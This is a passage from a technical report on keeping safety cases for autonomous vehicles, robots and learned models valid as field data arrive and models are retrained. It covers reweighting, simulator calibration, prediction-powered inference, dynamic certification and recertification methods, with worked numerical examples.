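The tests also lose value if the driving policy and the learned world model share blind spots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argue that the evaluator must be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and cover the relevant conditions. A company might train both the policy and the world model on recordings from the same fleet. If those recordings never show cargo lying in the lane, the policy may not have learned to avoid it and the generated tests are unlikely to include it.

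Searching for failures is a safer use of a learned world model. When a generated run ends in a collision, engineers can recreate the situation on a track to check whether the failure is real. Developers can also use the model to decide which releases to test physically first, if they have checked its rankings on similar releases. A run without a collision is much weaker evidence until paired tests have shown how often such passes are wrong. Those tests have to include dangerous actions by the driving policy, because recordings of human driving contain few of them.

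## How a case is fitted to what has been observed

Records from service often contradict the numbers in a safety case. It may rain more often than the engineers assumed, or a car may fail on the road in situations it handled in simulation. Engineers can then replace the assumed frequencies, rebuild recorded events in a simulator, use real results to correct simulated ones, or change the case's claims. Each of these brings the case closer to the observations, but a case that fits past events perfectly can still be wrong about future ones, and some ways of improving the fit only hide the risk.

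### Replacing assumed frequencies

The easiest correction changes only how much each situation counts in the risk sum. It requires an estimate of the probability of harm in each situation and a record of how often the fleet encounters it.

Suppose a car has a 10⁻³ chance of a harmful event on a rainy trip and a 10⁻⁵ chance on a dry one. The safety case assumes that 5% of trips are rainy, so the risk per trip is

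0.05 × 10⁻³ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.95 × 10⁻⁵

After a year, trip records and weather data show that 15% of trips were rainy:

0.15 × 10⁻³ + 0.85 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.585 × 10⁻⁴

The risk is 2.7 times as high, although the car drives exactly as before. If the approved limit is 10⁻⁴ per trip, the claim is now false.

Engineers who have kept their individual test runs can make the same correction without repeating them. They give each run an importance weight, the observed frequency of its situation divided by the assumed one:

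w(s) = P_observed(s) / P_assumed(s)

The new risk estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ w(sᵢ) hᵢ

Here sᵢ is the situation in run i, and hᵢ is 1 if the run ended in harm and 0 otherwise. Each rainy run now has a weight of 3, and each dry run about 0.89.

The formula fails for situations that the engineers never sampled, and the only remedy is to test in them. If the case assumed no snow, the weight for snow involves a division by zero. The software shows no error message, because it averages the runs it has and none of them is snowy. If 1% of trips are in snow and each of those trips has a 10⁻² chance of harm, snow adds 10⁻⁴ to the risk per trip, more than the entire original estimate.

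Situations with very few samples cause a milder version of the problem. If only 10 of 10,000 simulated runs were in fog, but 5% of the fleet's trips are in fog, each foggy run gets a weight of 50. A single failure among the ten then adds half a percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

Developers can also use importance sampling, in which they deliberately sample dangerous situations more often and use the weights to correct for the distortion. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that researchers have used it to estimate the safety of a driving policy in simulation. They warn that the real mix of environments is hard to model, which can bias the result. Reweighting also assumes that each situation is as likely to lead to harm as it was in the tests. If the additional rain falls in cloudbursts and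 the tests used drizzle, a weight of 3 is too low.

An assumed frequency can also be built into a safety performance indicator. Denney and Pai start from a limit of one runway excursion per million taxi operations. Assuming that 10% of operations take place in their scenario of a wet runway at dusk, they convert this limit to one excursion per 100,000 operations in that scenario. If the share rose to 20%, an aircraft exactly at the converted limit would have two excursions in that scenario for every million taxi operations overall. The overall risk would be at least twice the target, but the indicator would not show a breach.

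### Rebuilding logged events

Reweighting uses recordings only to count situations. Engineers can also use recordings to reconstruct individual events. This is an example of what Lambertenghi and colleagues call real2sim, which means using real-world information to build or calibrate simulated content.

If a van cuts in close in front of a driverless car, for example, engineers can take both vehicles' paths from the log and recreate the scene in an engineered simulator. They first run the software version that was in the car. If the simulated car does not brake as the real one did, they calibrate the simulator by adjusting quantities such as tyre friction or brake delay until the two match. They can then vary the van's speed and the gap to see how close the event came to a collision, and run later software versions in the same scenes.

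A simulator may match a recorded event even with the wrong settings. Suppose the car took 20.7 metres to stop from 60 km/h. A simulated car with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² needs the same distance, but so does one with a delay of 0.05 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, the first needs 6.0 metres and the second needs 5.4. If the engineers chose the second pair of settings when the first was correct, the simulator would reproduce the recorded stop but stop the car 0.6 metres too early from 30 km/h. Recordings of stops from several speeds would reveal the error.

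If a new software version brakes earlier than the recorded car did, a nearby van's logged path may no longer make sense. The engineers then have to replace that path with a model of the van's driver, which is another assumption to check.

Simulating variants of a logged event, such as a cut-in, does not show how often those variants occur on real roads. If 50 of 1,000 variants end in a collision, engineers can put the probability of a collision in such a cut-in at 5% only when they drew speeds and gaps in the proportions found on real roads. If they chose the variants evenly or searched for the worst ones, they need to reweight the results first.

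Running new software in a scene reconstructed from a real log is still a simulated test, even though the scene looks like real evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore separate the real data used to build a simulation from the data used to evaluate it.

Badithela and colleagues calibrated the lighting in their simulator to make the robot perform as well as possible. Calibrating for this goal would be risky in a safety case because it favours settings that hide failures. In their experiments, however, the simulated scores were still slightly lower than the real ones, and their method corrects for the remaining error.

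### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

That method is prediction-powered inference, which combines many easily made predictions with a few trusted measurements. Researchers have used it to classify galaxies, with a computer labelling many images and people labelling a few of them. Badithela and colleagues treat a simulated test as the prediction and the matching physical test as the trusted measurement.

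Engineers run n tests in both worlds and N further tests only in simulation. They take the failure rate from the further simulated tests and add the simulator's average error in the paired ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here f is the simulated result and Y is the real one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

In the earlier example of 200 paired tests, the car failed 8 times in reality and 5 times in simulation. The simulator therefore underestimated the failure rate by 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. If the car fails in 2% of 10,000 further simulated runs, the corrected estimate of its real failure rate is 2% + 1.5% = 3.5%.

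The gain in precision depends on how much the difference Y − f varies. The difference is +1 for the four failures that the simulator missed, −1 for the one false alarm, and 0 for the other 195 tests. Its variance is about 0.025, compared with 0.038 for the real results alone. The 95% margin around the estimate is about 2.2 points either way, whereas the 200 real tests alone give an estimate of 4% with a margin of 2.7 points. Reaching the smaller margin without a simulator would take about 305 physical tests, so the simulation replaces roughly 105.

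Running a million more simulations would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. The engineers must choose the pairs at random from the same mix of situations as the simulated runs. If they chose easy tests to run on the track, they would underestimate the simulator's error in difficult conditions and add too small a correction.

Badithela and colleagues tried their version, SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a three-dimensional model of each for an engineered simulator. They tested two policies. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that they trained further on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, giving partial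 credit for a successful grasp. Each estimate used 60 paired results and between 700 and 2,100 additional simulated ones.

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
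| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The 90% confidence interval for the tomato policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. For π₀ with four starting positions, the researchers reused simulated objects to get 50,000 extra results, but the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000.

The last row is the most relevant to a safety case, because systems that need one usually succeed nearly every time. With the hardest starting position removed, π₀ scored 0.98 on average, so the real results barely varied and there was almost nothing for the simulator to predict. The simulator's errors varied more than the real results did, and adding simulations could not make the estimate more precise.

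Rare failures also make it easy to claim too much precision. A driving release that fails once in 100,000 encounters will probably pass all 200 physical tests. If it also passes them all in simulation, the correction is zero, and the ordinary formula gives that correction a margin of error of zero. But by the 3/p rule, up to 1.5% of tests could still pass in simulation and fail in reality. Badithela and colleagues avoid this problem by using confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples but are wider.

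The researchers tested whether the intervals contained the true value at the stated rate. They treated one simulator setting as reality and another with different lighting as the simulation, and took the true value from 400 held-out tests. A rival method, control variates, seemed to become less reliable as they added simulated results, so its intervals could look precise but miss the true value too often.

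The choice of additional objects is a weaker point. The mathematical guarantee requires the physical and simulation-only tests to use objects from the same population, but the additional objects came from an online repository. In simulation, π₀ scored 0.82 on average with copies of the physical objects and 0.77 with the repository's objects. The gap may be due to chance, but if the repository's objects are harder, the method corrects for the simulator's inaccuracy and not for the change of objects. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching digital copies exists yet.

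As with learned world models, the correction may not carry over to a new version of the policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls for new validation after a policy update, even if the simulator is unchanged.

### Changing the permitted uses

If the corrected risk is too high, the operator can improve the system or narrow the claim. In the rain example, restricting the car to dry weather reduces the risk from 1.585 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per trip, provided the car never drives in rain. If wrong forecasts mean that it drives in rain on 1% of its trips, the risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the figure in the new claim. The safety case therefore needs evidence that a restriction works, such as a record of how often the car ends up in conditions it was supposed to avoid.

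Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose making such changes a normal part of approval. A regulator would approve specific uses in specific contexts, such as parcel delivery in a suburb, and revise the list as evidence arrives. They compare this with how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses under close supervision, then broadens the approval.

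One proposal has three stages of testing. Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a mathematical model, and the system may not exist yet. Transitional testing puts the system into real or very realistic settings under tight control, and deliberately includes difficult ones to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the approved contexts. Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn something that contradicts the model.

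In the example, a delivery drone shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. The drone must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and an incident occurs if it lands where the robot is. In the model, p₁ is the probability that the drone loses its connection at each step, and p₂ is the probability that a grounded drone regains it. A model checker finds the flight plan that gives the best chance of delivering the parcel without an incident.

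At first the designers know little about either number and assume that they are equal. The calculated chance of success is then at least about 93%. Later tests show that p₁ and p₂ differ, so the designers use the model to calculate the chance of success for every combination of the two. They might then permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. The suburb meets this limit, but the city does not, because concrete buildings block the signal. To add the city to the approved contexts, the designers could fit a better radio or put up more signal towers. They could also let the drone land on rooftops, out of the robot's way. In the model this prevents collisions whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but the drone may have to wait on a roof for so long that the designers would need to model its battery too.

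A measured value just below the limit would not be enough to approve a context. If the drone loses its connection in 10 of 100 steps, the estimate for p₁ is 0.10, but the 95% range runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, which includes values above the limit of 0.15. With 40 losses in 400 steps, the range is roughly 0.07 to 0.13, entirely below the limit. Both calculations assume that the losses are independent, which is doubtful if one tall building causes most of them.

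Bakirtzis and colleagues go too far in suggesting that once tests and model agree, certification has ensured acceptable behaviour. Their own caveat about wrong or imperfect assumptions indicates this. Agreement in the suburb is weak evidence about the city, and the drone example is a calculation on a simplified grid, without any flights. The link between a measurable quantity and permission to operate is useful because it lets a designer work out before deployment which observations would lead to operation being allowed or ruled out in a given context.

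### Checking the argument again while the system runs

In dynamic certification, people revise the model between periods of operation. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that automates a narrower version of this task while the system is running. ENTRUST is for software that changes its own settings when conditions change. It links the model checker's probabilities to measurements in service, a link that the nuclear inspection robot's automated argument lacked.

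ENTRUST uses Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states with a probability or rate for each move between them. Some of these probabilities and rates are unknown before deployment. When a monitor reports a change, the software puts the new value into the model and runs the PRISM model checker again. If the current settings no longer meet the requirements, the software looks for settings that do, switches to them and inserts the new result into the safety argument, which has placeholders for this evidence. Engineers complete the rest of the argument before deployment, including proof that the software will always fall back to a safe state when it finds no acceptable settings.

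One prototype is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. It begins with sensors 2 and 3 on and travels at 2.8 metres per second. Sensor 3 then slows from four measurements a second to one. With the old settings, the vehicle would take 13 accurate measurements in 10 metres. ENTRUST checks 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, discards those that break a requirement, and picks the one with the best balance of energy and speed. It switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, and raises the speed to 3.2 metres per second. If ENTRUST cannot find acceptable settings within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

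The other prototype is a currency-trading system that must complete at least 90% of its tasks. When the reliability of a market-data service drops from 0.976 to 0.9, the software switches to a competing service with a reliability of 0.995.

Calinescu and colleagues report that both prototypes chose the right settings after every simulated change. Checking all the alternatives took less than two seconds, but the time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so the version they tested can handle at most hundreds of combinations. ENTRUST also keeps every past version of the argument with its evidence, so an auditor can see what the case claimed on a given day.

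In the trading experiment, the controller received the new reliability directly. In normal service, it would have to estimate it from successes and failures, for example with the beta-binomial update. If its earlier estimate was weighted as 1,000 calls, then after 100 more calls at the lower reliability the estimate would still be about 0.97, and that figure would appear in a regenerated argument as current evidence.

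Re-estimation also changes only the numbers that the system monitors. The underwater vehicle tracks how often its sensors report but does not check their accuracy. If a sensor delivered wrong readings on time, the model would not change, and the argument would still include the claim that there were enough accurate measurements. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements and the underlying system are correct, and their experiments used only simulated changes.

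### Digital twins of collaborative robots

Collaborative robots, or cobots, work beside people and sometimes touch them, so their safety depends on details of a workplace that changes often. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular physical system, and engineers can update it with data from that system. This makes it well suited to combining calibration with a dynamic safety case.

In a paper at the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Buysse and colleagues propose patterns for continually revised safety cases. They start from the safety standards for collaborative robots and derive safety performance indicators from the resulting argument. They examine whether an operator can monitor, reassess and update claims about features such as hand-guiding, in which a worker moves the arm directly, and limits on force and speed. The digital twin is meant to reduce uncertainty and cover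 situations that the physical robot has not encountered.

Suppose a safety case assumes that a robot arm stops within 100 millimetres when a person comes close. Worn brakes lengthen the measured stops to 120 millimetres, so the indicator breaches its threshold. Engineers update the arm's digital twin with the new braking force and use the twin to find a safe speed. If braking distance grows with the square of speed, the arm must move about 9% more slowly to stop within 100 millimetres again. The engineers test the new speed on the physical arm before changing the case.

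The University of York reports that its CSI:Cobot project with Sheffield used digital twins to test safety and security measures. The team also worked with the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, to develop a way to find hazardous events using a twin. It saw an opportunity to store safety information in the twin, which could lead to generating safety cases automatically.

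Automation makes errors in the twin more serious, because the same model would then produce both the evidence and the argument. In *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations*, Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023) consider trust in that evidence over the twin's whole life cycle. In the brake example, a twin that was accurate at installation would be wrong a year later if nobody updated it with the new stopping distances.

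### When a good fit hides the risk

Engineers who adjust a case after each incident can *fit it to the past*. Suppose they rebuild 40 logged near misses and improve the software until it passes every one. This is useful work, but passing all 40 is weak evidence of how the software will handle the next near miss, because they changed it specifically to pass those tests. A better check is to test the software on 20 near misses from later months that the engineers have not seen. If it fails 8 of them, it handles the old incidents much better than new ones.

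Held-out data lose their value as a test once engineers use them to make changes. If the team studies the 8 failures and repairs the software, the next test needs new events. Two clips from the same foggy morning may show nearly the same scene, so using one for development and the other for testing makes the test too easy. Splitting the data by date or place reduces this problem.

*Selective logging* distorts the case before fitting begins. Many events are too ordinary to store, so a fleet might upload only trips on which a car brakes hard. In the rain example, suppose cars brake hard on 30% of rainy trips and 5% of dry ones. About 51% of the uploaded trips would then be rainy, although only 15% of all trips are. Engineers who used 51% in the risk sum would overestimate the risk more than threefold.

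Missing records can also make a car look safer than it is. If wet equipment causes half of all recordings from rainy trips to fail, rain appears on only 8% of recorded trips and the calculated risk is 43% too low. Uploads triggered by hard braking also leave out near misses with pedestrians the car never detected. An operator can limit these errors by also storing a random sample of all trips, chosen before departure, and counting the recordings that fail. Tests from Bakirtzis and colleagues' transitional stage need similar care because developers deliberately choose difficult settings, so the test data does not show how often those settings occur in normal use.

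*Redefining the claim after a failure* is harder to judge, because the same step can be a sensible precaution. Operators and regulators restrict service after some robotaxi incidents, and stopping quickly protects people while engineers investigate. But it is a mistake to treat the remaining record as proof that the restricted service is safe.

A fleet might have three crashes in a million trips, all by chance. The operator looks at ten conditions, such as day or night and weekday or weekend, each of which splits the trips in half independently of the others. Any one condition has a 25% chance of putting all three crashes in the same half, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten conditions does this. If one does, the operator can exclude the half with the crashes and report 500,000 trips without a crash, even though the risk on those trips is the same as before.

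Evidence for the narrower claim should therefore come from trips made after the restriction, or from older data that nobody examined when choosing the restriction. An explanation that engineers can test separately also helps. If all three crashes happened at dusk and track tests show that the camera misses pedestrians in low light, the tests support the restriction with evidence beyond the pattern of crashes.

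Before data collection starts, the safety case should state each limit, how much data will be collected and what action will follow a breach. An operator who measures 0.17 for lost connections before setting a limit can choose 0.20 and find a plausible reason for it. Had the operator already set the limit at 0.15, the same result would have shown that the context is not yet acceptable. Developers may later have good reason to change a limit, but a dated version history, such as the one ENTRUST keeps, lets a reviewer see whether they changed it before or after the result.

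## What must be argued again when the model is retrained

Retraining replaces the model that the safety case describes. The hazards, the streets and the rest of the car may stay the same, but the test results, failure rates and monitor thresholds came from the old model. Engineers must then decide which parts of the argument still hold. Repeating all the work is slow and expensive, but if they repeat too little, the case will contain claims with no supporting evidence about the new model.

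### Why a better average is not enough

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall and still be more dangerous. Suppose 90% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen by day and 10% at dusk, and a miss at dusk is ten times as likely to injure someone. With these invented error rates, the results are:

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed by day | 2% | 1% |
| Pedestrians missed at dusk | 4% | 8% |
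| Pedestrians missed overall | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Risk of injury, relative to the old network | 1 | 1.5 |

The new network misses almost a quarter fewer pedestrians, but the risk of injury is about 50% higher.

A small change to the training data may cause a large change in the model's behaviour. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) warn that developers may be unable to predict the effects of even minor data changes. For example, adding images of cyclists could change how a network responds to pedestrians, because the network uses many of the same parameters for both.

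Monitors set up for the old network can also become unreliable. In the earlier example, a detector missed 20 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing, so the engineers set the alarm to trigger at 22. If retraining halves the misses to 10 and nobody changes the trigger, the misses can rise back to 20 without setting off the alarm.

Retraining can also cause false alarms. Picardi and colleagues describe a farm drone whose camera has six colour channels, each of which may have its own learned component. When channels 1, 3 and 4 give the same answer, channel 2 agrees 98% of the time, so a monitor can check for lower agreement, which suggests that conditions have changed. If engineers retrain the network for channel 2 and it then agrees 95% of the time, the monitor may report a change in the fields that has not happened.

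### Which parts of the case can stay

Engineers can trace the effects of retraining more easily if the safety argument follows the steps of development. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, arranges the safety case for a learned component this way. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS. The last column below illustrates what might follow if developers retrain a pedestrian detector with 5,000 additional images taken at dusk.

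| Stage | What the engineers argue | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | They understand the component's role, environment and hazards | Keep, if none of these has changed |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on the model's errors reflect the system's safety requirements | Keep, if the limits still fit |
| 3. Data | The training and test data suit the requirements | Check the new images and labels, and the new overall mix |
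| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method is sound | Record the new training and repeat the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers did not use | Repeat |
| 6. Deployment | The model works on the real hardware, and monitors check the assumptions | Repeat the integration tests and revise the monitors |

Paterson and colleagues specify that the sixth stage applies to every later update. In their example, developers train a road-sign detector with one software library, but the vehicle needs a lighter version of the detector that stores its parameters less precisely. Tests of the original network do not show how the compressed one performs, so the engineers repeat them on the vehicle's hardware.

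Even the first stage may need to be revisited. When hospitals began using a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, its developers discovered a hazard they had missed during design. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. Paterson and colleagues report that such discoveries led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis.

According to Picardi and colleagues, current practice would require developers to repeat all of AMLAS and write a new safety case after any retraining. They propose *transfer assurance*, in which engineers keep some parts of the case fixed and reassess the others. The name comes from transfer learning, which keeps much of a trained network fixed and retrains only some layers.

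The process begins when a monitor fires or a developer wants to improve the model. People assess which parts of the safety case the change affects and record their reasons. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of changing the model. If they choose retraining, they plan it together with the assurance work, because a smaller change to the model might leave less to reassess. They then repeat the affected parts of AMLAS and update the monitors. The proposal covers only successive retrained releases, not online learning.

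Reusing evidence could save work on the data, because old images keep their labels when the network changes. Evidence about behaviour is harder to reuse. Even if the layers that recognise a pedestrian's outline stay fixed, their output passes through retrained layers, which may now ignore it in fog. Engineers therefore have to test the whole network's output again, even if 95% of its parameters are unchanged. Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model that developers have trained in increments.

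### Searching the argument for invalid evidence

A large safety case may cite hundreds of results, and engineers can easily overlook one that a change affects. Cheng, Doan and colleagues propose making the safety argument searchable in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022). They tag each assumption and piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance", and express its content as a measurable quantity or a logical formula. A query then finds everything with the relevant tags, and software checks whether each formula or limit still holds.

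Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network for emergency braking. The safety case contains the claim that false alarms are only a nuisance, because nothing will hit the vehicle from behind when it stops for an object that does not exist. Slightly simplified, the supporting formula is:

d(t) ≥ b and FP(t) and F(t) → d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T

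Here d is the gap to the vehicle behind, and b is the longest distance that vehicle needs to brake. FP(t) means the network has reported a nonexistent object at time t, and F(t) means the combined sensors also indicate something close ahead. T is the time the factory vehicle takes to stop. The formula means that if the gap is long enough when a false alarm occurs, it will not close before the factory vehicle has stopped.

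Suppose the vehicle behind drives at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 m/s² and follows at a distance of 1.5 metres. It needs 1 metre to stop, so the gap is safe. In another factory it drives at 3 metres per second and needs 2.25 metres, so the gap is too short. A search for "braking distance" finds the formula, but software that evaluates only the complete formula will still report it as true, because an "if–then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The software must separately check the condition, which is that the gap is long enough.

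Retraining can make false alarms more frequent. Suppose the new network gives 20 false alarms a day instead of 10, and the vehicle behind is too close 1% of the time. A dangerous stop would then happen about every five days instead of every ten. The formula would still hold despite this change, so the safety case also needs a numerical limit on false alarms.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three possible results of such a search. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers can simply update the stored values, although Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence is no longer valid, more data or other improvements may restore it. If the network's task changes, for example from drawing boxes around objects to labelling every pixel, the network can fail in new ways, and people will probably have to restructure the argument.

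The group built a prototype that highlights invalid evidence, but reports no measurements of how much affected evidence the prototype finds or misses. The prototype cannot find evidence that is untagged or wrongly tagged. It may also save little time after retraining, because nearly everything tagged "detection" needs checking again.

### From regression tests to rollback

Developers can put a retrained model into service gradually. *Physical AI* distinguishes releasing new parameters, which requires validation first, from activating them on a robot. An operator can therefore store a release on every car and activate it on only a few. The numbers in the following steps are invented.

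*Regression tests* run the old and new versions on the same recordings and simulated scenes. Suppose the old detector misses 200 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 150. The new detector may have found 140 of the pedestrians the old one missed, but missed 90 that the old one found. Engineers need to examine those 90, especially if most were in the same conditions. Regression tests can show that a known ability has become worse, but they can't find problems in situations that nobody recorded or simulated.

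*Shadow mode* then tests the new version on live data from current streets before it controls any car, and shows whether it runs fast enough on the car's computer. If the old detector misses 2,000 pedestrians over 100,000 miles and the new one misses 1,300, the two might disagree about 1,700 people and both miss another 800. Comparing the detectors will not reveal those 800, and people have to label the disagreements to determine which detector was right. Shadow mode is less informative about driving decisions because it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version.

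*A limited rollout* provides the first evidence from public roads with the new version in control. Suppose the operator activates it on 50 of 1,000 cars, and those 50 drive 300,000 miles in a month. If the operator chooses the cars at random, both versions will drive in similar weather and traffic, so a difference in how often they brake hard is probably due to the release. The evidence about rare harms is weaker, because by the 3/p rule, 300,000 miles without an injury supports only the claim that injuries occur less than once per 100,000 miles. The old version's record can add some confidence, but only as far as the developer can justify believing that the new version is no worse.

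*Rollback* returns the cars to the previous version. It limits how long a bad release stays in use, but does not show that any version is safe. The operator also has to notice the fault first. If 1,000 cars together drive 200,000 miles a day and a fault injures one person per million miles, the first injury will occur after five days on average, and the operator may need several injuries to distinguish the fault from chance. The old version may also no longer suit the cars, for example because they have new cameras. Operators should restore the old version's monitors, thresholds and safety case along with its network, and check that the safety case's assumptions still hold.

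### Models that learn during operation

Online learning may leave no time for people to test each version. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues describe an early attempt to control it in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023). They work for the US Navy and want software that can track activity on aircraft carrier decks.

Their system uses several neural networks, each with two sets of parameters. Incoming data change the active set, while a reserved set stays fixed until the system replaces it. A replacement has to meet three conditions:

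- A human supervisor approves it, unless someone has switched off this requirement.
- The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
- The reserved parameters no longer meet those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the system is set to maximise performance.

A monitor also checks the system on stored test data to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. The monitor can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down. Live images have no labels, so the monitor relies on indirect signs, such as the networks' confidence and how closely an image resembles their training data.

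Goodman and colleagues tested the system on small pictures of rotated digits, not on images of a ship. One network trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees classified all the digits correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. They then rotated the incoming digits further at each step. Retraining made no significant difference when the rotation changed quickly, but when it changed slowly, a system that retrained and quickly replaced old data stayed accurate well beyond its original range.

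The description of the experiment leaves some doubt about what made the difference. The "quick" changes were 10 degrees per step and the "slow" ones 5 to 20 degrees, so the rates overlap. The researchers also ran each set of trials only three times. The system adds images to its training data when it is confident about their labels, so a confident mistake could enter the training data and make the same mistake more likely.

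### Certifying a range of parameters in advance

Another approach is to work out in advance how far the parameters can move without breaking a requirement. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region of parameter values, called a locally invariant domain, within which the model provably keeps a chosen property. The developer can then retrain the model freely, as long as the parameters stay inside the region.

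Let θ be the current parameters and φ(θ, x, y) the model's error on input x when the correct answer is y. A connected region T that contains θ is certified for the limit δ if

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where E means the average over the kind of data on which the requirement applies.

To make the calculation manageable, the researchers give each parameter its own interval, so the region is a box. Suppose a simple detector multiplies an input of 2 by a parameter w and reports a pedestrian if the result exceeds 0.5. If w lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and the detector always reports the pedestrian. Widening the interval to include 0.2 would make it unsafe for this input, because the result could fall to 0.4, which is below the threshold.

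For a neural network, the software carries such intervals through every layer to calculate, for each test image, the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible scores for the wrong ones. It counts the image as correct only if the correct answer's lowest score is above the highest score of every wrong answer. An optimisation algorithm makes the box as large as it can while keeping the worst-case error within the limit, and a final calculation checks the result.

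During retraining, if a parameter leaves its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest endpoint. In the simple example, an update to w = 0.9 becomes w = 0.7. The guarantee covers every point in the box, so it holds even if the new training data are wrong or malicious. To keep the guarantees for several earlier tasks, the parameters have to stay where the boxes for those tasks overlap.

The calculation uses a sample of N test cases, so the developer has to allow for chance. For 95% confidence, the worst-case error in the sample must be below the limit by at least

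√(ln(20)/(2N))

With 10,000 cases, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a claim that the average error is at most 5% requires a worst-case error of at most 3.8% in the sample. The method is unsuitable for very rare failures, because reducing the margin to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion cases.

### What the certificates achieved

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. They also tested photographs of animals and vehicles, retraining only the last part of a larger network. Their method's accuracy was generally competitive with that of established methods, which reduce forgetting but guarantee nothing. When every task with the photographs was to decide whether the picture showed an animal, their method was consistently more accurate, although the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy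 the established methods achieved.

A guarantee about old tasks can leave too little freedom to learn new ones. The researchers tried to choose boxes that left useful parameters free, by fixing some of the others. In one digit test, the average accuracy on the second task over 15 runs was:

| How the box was chosen | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 20% |
| 5% of parameters fixed, using the first task's data | 39% |
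| 82.5% fixed, using some data from the second task | 73% |
| 95% fixed, using some data from the second task | 5–7% |

The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points in the middle two rows. The results suggest that the method works best when developers know roughly what the model will have to learn next. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

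The researchers also applied the method to classifiers for hate speech and for sentiment in several languages. They kept large language models fixed and retrained only one layer that used the models' output. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data, though accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower.

A driving network would be much harder to certify. The calculated intervals become too wide as they pass through many layers, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. The experiments avoided much of this problem by using a small network or retraining only the last part of a large one.

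The guarantee also covers only the property and data that the developers specify. Suppose it allows the average error to rise by one percentage point, and 0.5% of the test images show fog. The updated network could fail on every foggy image without breaking the guarantee. Developers could certify fog separately and keep the parameters inside both boxes, but they would need enough foggy data. Herd and colleagues' data include only 22 people in fog, and with that many independent cases the margin for chance is 26 percentage points. A certificate based on old streets does not apply to new ones, and accuracy on single images does not show how the whole car will drive.

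### Automatic recertification is largely untested

There is very little direct evidence that software can renew a complete safety case after retraining. Picardi and colleagues expect people to assess the impact of each change, because the assessment requires judgement about the safety case and the reasons for its monitors. Goodman and colleagues' design includes a "Certifier" that would predict whether the system will keep meeting its requirements and when it is likely to fail, but they left experiments on it for later. Calinescu and colleagues' software updated arguments automatically, but after changes in a system's settings rather than after retraining.

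A direct test would give the software retrained models with known faults and count how often it wrongly keeps an old piece of evidence. Even if it made no such mistake with 100 faulty models, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that its error rate is below about 3%. The test would also have to include faults the software's designers had not expected.

### Updating a learned world model

The consequences of retraining a learned world model depend on how it is used. Wang and colleagues distinguish between using such a model to plan actions, to train a policy and to evaluate a policy. If a car uses the model to plan, an update changes how the car drives, so the model needs the same tests as any other retrained component.

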